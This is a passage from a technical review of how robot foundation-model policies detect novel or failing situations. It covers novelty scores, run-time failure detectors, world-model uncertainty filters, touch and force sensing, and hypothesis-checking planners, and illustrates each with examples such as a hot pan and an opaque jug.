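3. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest cluster:

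   S(z) = min_k √((z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)).

4. A small network turns the score into probabilities for "act", "think" and "abstain", and the robot follows the most likely one.

If the decision is "think", the vision-language model describes the scene and suggests sub-goals. The software adds this text to the instruction and scores the scene again. The robot goes ahead only if the second decision is "act".

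The formula measures distance relative to the spread of the robot's data in each direction, whereas plain distance gives every direction equal weight. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A scene 2 units from the centre scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. If a robot has worked on many different tablecloths, a new one would therefore score as only slightly unusual.

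The small network learns from scenes labelled "act" if they come from successful runs and "abstain" if they come from failed ones. The researchers created the "think" examples by blending the embeddings of successes and failures.

The metric is macro F1, as in the collision tests. The F1 score for each decision is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of scenes given that decision that should have received it) and recall (the share of scenes that should have received that decision that did).

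| What the small network receives | F1 with SmolVLA | F1 with π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture score, images and instruction | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Mixture score, images only | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, images only | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| The embeddings themselves | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Mixture score, instruction only | 54.8% | 55.0% |

Adding the instruction raised the score by only about 1.5 points, so the detector responds mostly to how the scene looks. The detector reached 83% with 5% of the data, though that was still about 3,200 samples. These figures probably depend partly on how well the network recognises the artificial blends, because the recorded runs contained no natural examples of "think".

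The test on a real robot arm is more informative. Izzo and colleagues refitted the detector to 100 recorded runs and tried 90 new ones. The robot went ahead in all 30 runs with familiar tasks. It refused in 25 of the 30 runs that involved new objects and ambiguous instructions, and 23 of those refusals prevented a failure. The signal rose in unfamiliar situations even though the embeddings came from a pretrained model, which counts against the silent-signal argument. But the new objects and ambiguous instructions appeared together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the objects.

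This detector also misses the hot pan, because it scores the scene only once, before contact, when the pan looks the same as a cold one. The reasoning step might identify heat as a possibility, but it runs only if the first score falls in the middle range, and the score would be low for a robot that had lifted many cold pans.

Recording an accident wouldn't solve this either. If a hot pan had once ruined a gripper, the software would have stored nearly the same embedding for that failure as for some successful runs.

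### Scoring every step of a run

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that keeps scoring while the robot works. In its simpler version, a small network g reads the robot model's last-layer activity e at each step, and the software adds up the results:

s_t = Σ_{τ ≤ t} σ(g(e_τ)),

where σ squeezes each output to between 0 and 1. The total grows during any run, so the software compares it with the totals of successful runs at the same step. Training requires both successful and failed runs, but developers only have to label how each run ended, not when it went wrong.

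The researchers held some tasks out of training to see whether the detector worked on tasks it had never covered. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, averaged over the simulated tests:

| Detector | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Distance scaled by spread, as in the formula for S(z) | 80.3% | 67.5% |
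| Lowest probability among the action tokens (two models only) | 55.8% | 61.6% |

The distance detectors matched the trained one on familiar tasks but lost 7 to 13 points on new ones. This happened even though their score also used failed runs, subtracting the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes. *SAFE* offers the likely reason that general-purpose robots often face new tasks and succeed at many of them. Distance from past experience can therefore measure novelty accurately but predict failure poorly.

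The trained detector looks for internal activity that different kinds of failure share. In one example, a robot dropped a pot and its internal activity moved into a region that is also typical of failed runs in other tasks. Detecting this can stop the robot from continuing without the pot, but it happens after the drop, too late to keep a glass from breaking.

Collecting examples of robot failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that needs none. It requires only the data used to fine-tune the robot model and some runs for setting thresholds. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high.

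The first score measures how far the model's last-layer activity lies from its activity on the fine-tuning data, again scaled by spread. The second score compares successive plans. Many robot models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so the old and new plans overlap. The software averages the gap between the two plans where they overlap and divides it by the range of movement in the new plan. A 3-centimetre gap scores 0.1 when the arm is sweeping across 30 centimetres and 1 when it is making a 3-centimetre adjustment.

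The score for disagreement between plans was better at detecting jerky movements, while the score for unusual activity was better at detecting a robot that kept retrying the same action. Using both scores added only 1% to 2% to the time each plan took and did not require the altered copies of the policy that perturbation-based detectors use.

The main tests covered six real tasks and altered versions of simulated ones, so they don't show how the detector would do on entirely new tasks. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 on the real tasks, but they depend on how often the robot fails, so they aren't comparable with the figures for *SAFE*. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss failures in which both the activity and the plans are consistent, such as when a robot confidently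 ignores part of its instruction. It could also miss the failure when a robot lifts a hot pan in a smooth, practised way.

Izzo and colleagues' detector did better than the one from *SAFE* on LIBERO-PRO, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 89.5%, even though it makes its prediction before the robot moves. This is partly because π0 succeeded in only about 3% to 7% of runs when the benchmark moved the objects, so recognising that kind of change was almost enough to predict the result. That clue is missing when the difference isn't visible, as with a full jug that looks empty.

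### Predicting what follows an action

A world model is a learned model that predicts the readings a robot's cameras and other sensors will give after an action. Its uncertainty about those readings and its prediction error once they arrive can each signal novelty.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train an ensemble on recordings of the robot to predict the next embedding from the current embedding z and the proposed action a. Their score, u, has the same form as the disagreement score for planners. They set the alarm threshold for u using recordings held back from training. A separate safety policy looks ahead and replaces an action with a safer one if the action seems likely to lead to a known kind of failure or to a situation where u is above that threshold.

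A novelty detector works better when it checks the action as well as the predicted scene, because a world model can respond to an unfamiliar action by predicting an ordinary scene. In one simulation, a car drove towards a danger zone missing from the training data, and the model predicted that it would jump abruptly to a safe place. A detector that checked only the predicted scene would have missed the error. In a related test, balanced accuracy was 77% for a detector that used the scene alone, 92% for the same method with the action included and 94% for ensemble disagreement.

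The researchers also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Safety filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

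Filtering by disagreement halved the failure rate. Filtering by total uncertainty, which also includes ordinary unpredictability, prevented slightly more failures but left the robot unable to finish over a quarter of the trials. Even the better filter overrode about 38% of the robot's actions. The filter also reduced failures on a real arm playing Jenga when the researchers replayed 50 movement sequences that had previously toppled the tower.

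This type of signal works better for the drinking glass than a score for the scene alone. For a robot that had held similar glasses lightly, the scene might be familiar but the action "squeeze harder" unfamiliar. But Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can still be wrong in familiar situations. If the robot has squeezed many sturdy glasses, the models in the ensemble may all predict that a fragile one that looks the same won't break.

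Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested both signals in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. Their world model receives a short history of camera images, readings from the robot's body, and actions. A pretrained network from NVIDIA compresses the images into embeddings, but the world model learns only from normal runs. It predicts a range for each number in the next embedding, and the average width of those ranges is its uncertainty.

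In a simulated task, a small tool pushed a T-shaped block into a slot. The researchers halved the friction under the block in some runs and removed it in others, and the model's uncertainty generally rose in both cases. A still image can't show friction, so the model probably detected the change from how the block had moved after earlier pushes. This suggests that a detector built on pretrained vision can detect a hidden physical property if it also receives a record of actions and their effects.

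The second test used recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre while a technician steered it remotely. With thresholds set on normal runs alone, uncertainty correctly classified 95.1% of the failed runs and 87.9% of the normal ones, or 92.0% overall. Prediction error correctly classified 87.9% of all runs, and distance from the nearest stored embedding 66.4%. These figures are averages over many thresholds, but they come from only nine failed runs and seven normal ones.

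In one failure, uncertainty rose shortly before the grippers dropped the cable, while they still visibly held it. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data. Once the dropped cable was out of view, uncertainty returned to normal, so a robot that checked only the latest score could treat the danger as over.

The opaque jug shows why these signals can succeed where a single image fails. The model makes the same prediction ŝ for a full jug and an empty one, but once the arm pulls upwards, the full one rises less than expected. The error

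e = ‖ŝ − s‖²

is then larger, where s is what the sensors actually report. The slow rise also becomes part of the history, which can increase the model's uncertainty about the next step.

Both signals work only after the robot has begun the action, and only if at least one sensor registers the difference. Extra weight changes how the arm moves but heat doesn't, so a model that predicts only images and joint positions would correctly predict every step of lifting a hot pan until the robot's fingertips began to soften.

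### Touch, force and heat

A direct physical reading doesn't depend on what the planner learned from the internet. The software can compare a reading r with the average μ and standard deviation σ of earlier readings:

novelty = |r − μ| / σ.

Suppose the jugs a robot has lifted weighed 0.4 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If its wrist force sensor then measures a new jug at 1.9 kilograms, that jug is 30 standard deviations from the average. This number would be high even if the planner were completely confident that it was lifting an ordinary jug.

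The robot can obtain such readings through cautious test actions. It could raise the jug by a centimetre and hold it over the worktop before carrying it across the room. The three test cases differ in how much the robot has to risk for a reading:

| Case | Useful reading | When it becomes available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | Surface temperature | Before contact, with an infrared sensor | Whether a shiny surface has distorted the reading |
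| Unlabelled bottle | Weight | After a small lift | What the liquid is |
| Drinking glass | Slip at the fingertips | After the grip has begun | How much more force the glass can take |

For the pan, a fixed limit, such as never gripping anything above 50°C with rubber fingertips, would be safer than a novelty score. If a robot had handled many hot pans with a heatproof tool, the score could stay low when it reached for one with its bare gripper, because its experience would already include high temperatures.

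ViTacPhys could usually identify the friction of new objects by combining touch with vision, which is some evidence that touch provides the missing information. But it was tested on measuring a property, not on deciding when to stop. The robot detectors above used cameras, instructions and readings of the robot's own position and movement, without touch or temperature sensors. Any claim about how well a tactile alarm would work beside a pretrained planner is therefore an inference.

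### Treating the planner's beliefs as guesses

A robot also needs a reason to carry out a test. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system that supplies this reason by treating a language model's predictions about a home as guesses to check.

When the robot lacks a fact it needs for a task, the language model proposes one. It might suggest that there is a burger in the fridge, that the burger is chicken or that pressing a button adds ten seconds to the timer. Each guess starts as "unknown" and comes with a condition for checking it, such as standing in front of the open fridge. The planner adds the checks to its possible actions. It also assigns a cost of 10 instead of 1 to actions on objects with unchecked guesses, so it usually checks first. If a guess proves wrong, the language model proposes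 another and the robot makes a new plan.

In one demonstration, a robot had to defrost food for 40 seconds in an unfamiliar microwave. It guessed that the increase button added ten seconds, pressed it and compared the display before and after. The button had added only five seconds, so the robot corrected its belief and set the right time.

HUME avoids false familiarity by labeling a guess "unknown" until the robot has checked it, however common the object is online. Xiao and colleagues chose these simple labels partly because foundation models don't yet give reliable probabilities for the knowledge they generate. Across five household tasks on a real robot, with three trials each, planners that checked their guesses succeeded more often than planners that accepted them as facts. The researchers retried failed movements and reset the scene after accidents such as drops, so the trials tested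 planning rather than handling.

The hot pan example shows three limits of HUME. The system looks for missing facts by comparing the instruction with what the robot already knows. Given "Serve a heated chicken burger," the language model makes guesses about heat and chicken because the instruction mentions both. "Bring me the pan" doesn't mention temperature, so nothing prompts the system to guess how hot the pan is.

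Even if the instruction asked for a cool pan, the robot would check the pan with a camera and a vision-language model. To check an object's attributes, it often picks the object up and turns it in front of the camera. This works for finding a red button on a remote control, but picking up a hot pan would cause the damage the check was meant to prevent.

The third problem is that some facts stop being true. Once HUME had learned what the microwave button did, it used that knowledge without checking again. That is sensible for a button, but a pan that was cold this morning may be hot now. To handle such changes, the system would have to record when it last checked each fact and how quickly that fact can change.

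Hazard knowledge could fill part of the gap. A planner that has learned that pans on stoves are often hot could add "this pan is cool" to the list even when the instruction doesn't mention heat, and check it with an infrared reading. But HUME's planner doesn't weigh the harm of being wrong, and Xiao and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic in risky decisions. The planner would need something like the rule that compares the expected harm with the effort of checking.

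### Pretraining on physical interaction

Developers could also try to supply the missing experience during pretraining. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company announcement from November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

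That is nearly 1,900 times as long as the PhyDEX recordings. At ten time steps a second, it contains about 9.7 billion steps, while LAION-2B contains two billion captioned images. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the two counts don't measure the same amount of information. Still, we can no longer safely assume that interaction data will always be tiny compared with internet data.

Generalist AI reports that more of this pretraining led to better performance on all 16 sets of tasks it tried. The error in predicting the next action followed a power law,

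L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the error. The gains carried over to real robots, with success rates of up to 99% in some cases when the company also used plenty of data for the specific task. The smallest models, with a billion parameters, stopped benefiting from more data early, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve.

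This supports the view that robots can learn handling skills at scale, which should help with knowledge about physical contact, such as how to hold a glass. It doesn't show whether the models can detect the limits of those skills. The announcement gives no measure of uncertainty or novelty and doesn't specify whether the recordings include touch, force or temperature.

Without temperature readings, recordings of people's choices could even make the hot pan look safer. A person who has just taken a pan from a cupboard knows it is cold and grabs it by the rim. The recording shows the pan and the grab, but not that the person knew the pan was cold. A model trained on thousands of such clips could learn to grab pans by the rim without learning when people avoid it. Recordings that included the temperature, or the cloth people reach for when a pan has been on the stove, would help prevent this.

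A shared dataset also makes other devices' experience count as the robot's own. If thousands of them have held wine glasses, a detector that uses all their recordings as its reference set will treat a wine glass as familiar, even if this robot has never held one and has more worn fingertips or a stronger grip. The detector would then wrongly treat how an object feels as familiar, in addition to how it looks.

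Developers can avoid some of this by pretraining on everyone's recordings but measuring novelty only against those of the particular robot, or of robots with the same hardware in similar condition. Miyai and colleagues' results with photographs suggest that this could work, since distance from the task's own data stayed informative after pretraining on similar images. Nobody appears to have tested it for touch, where sensor readings may also drift as the fingertips wear down.
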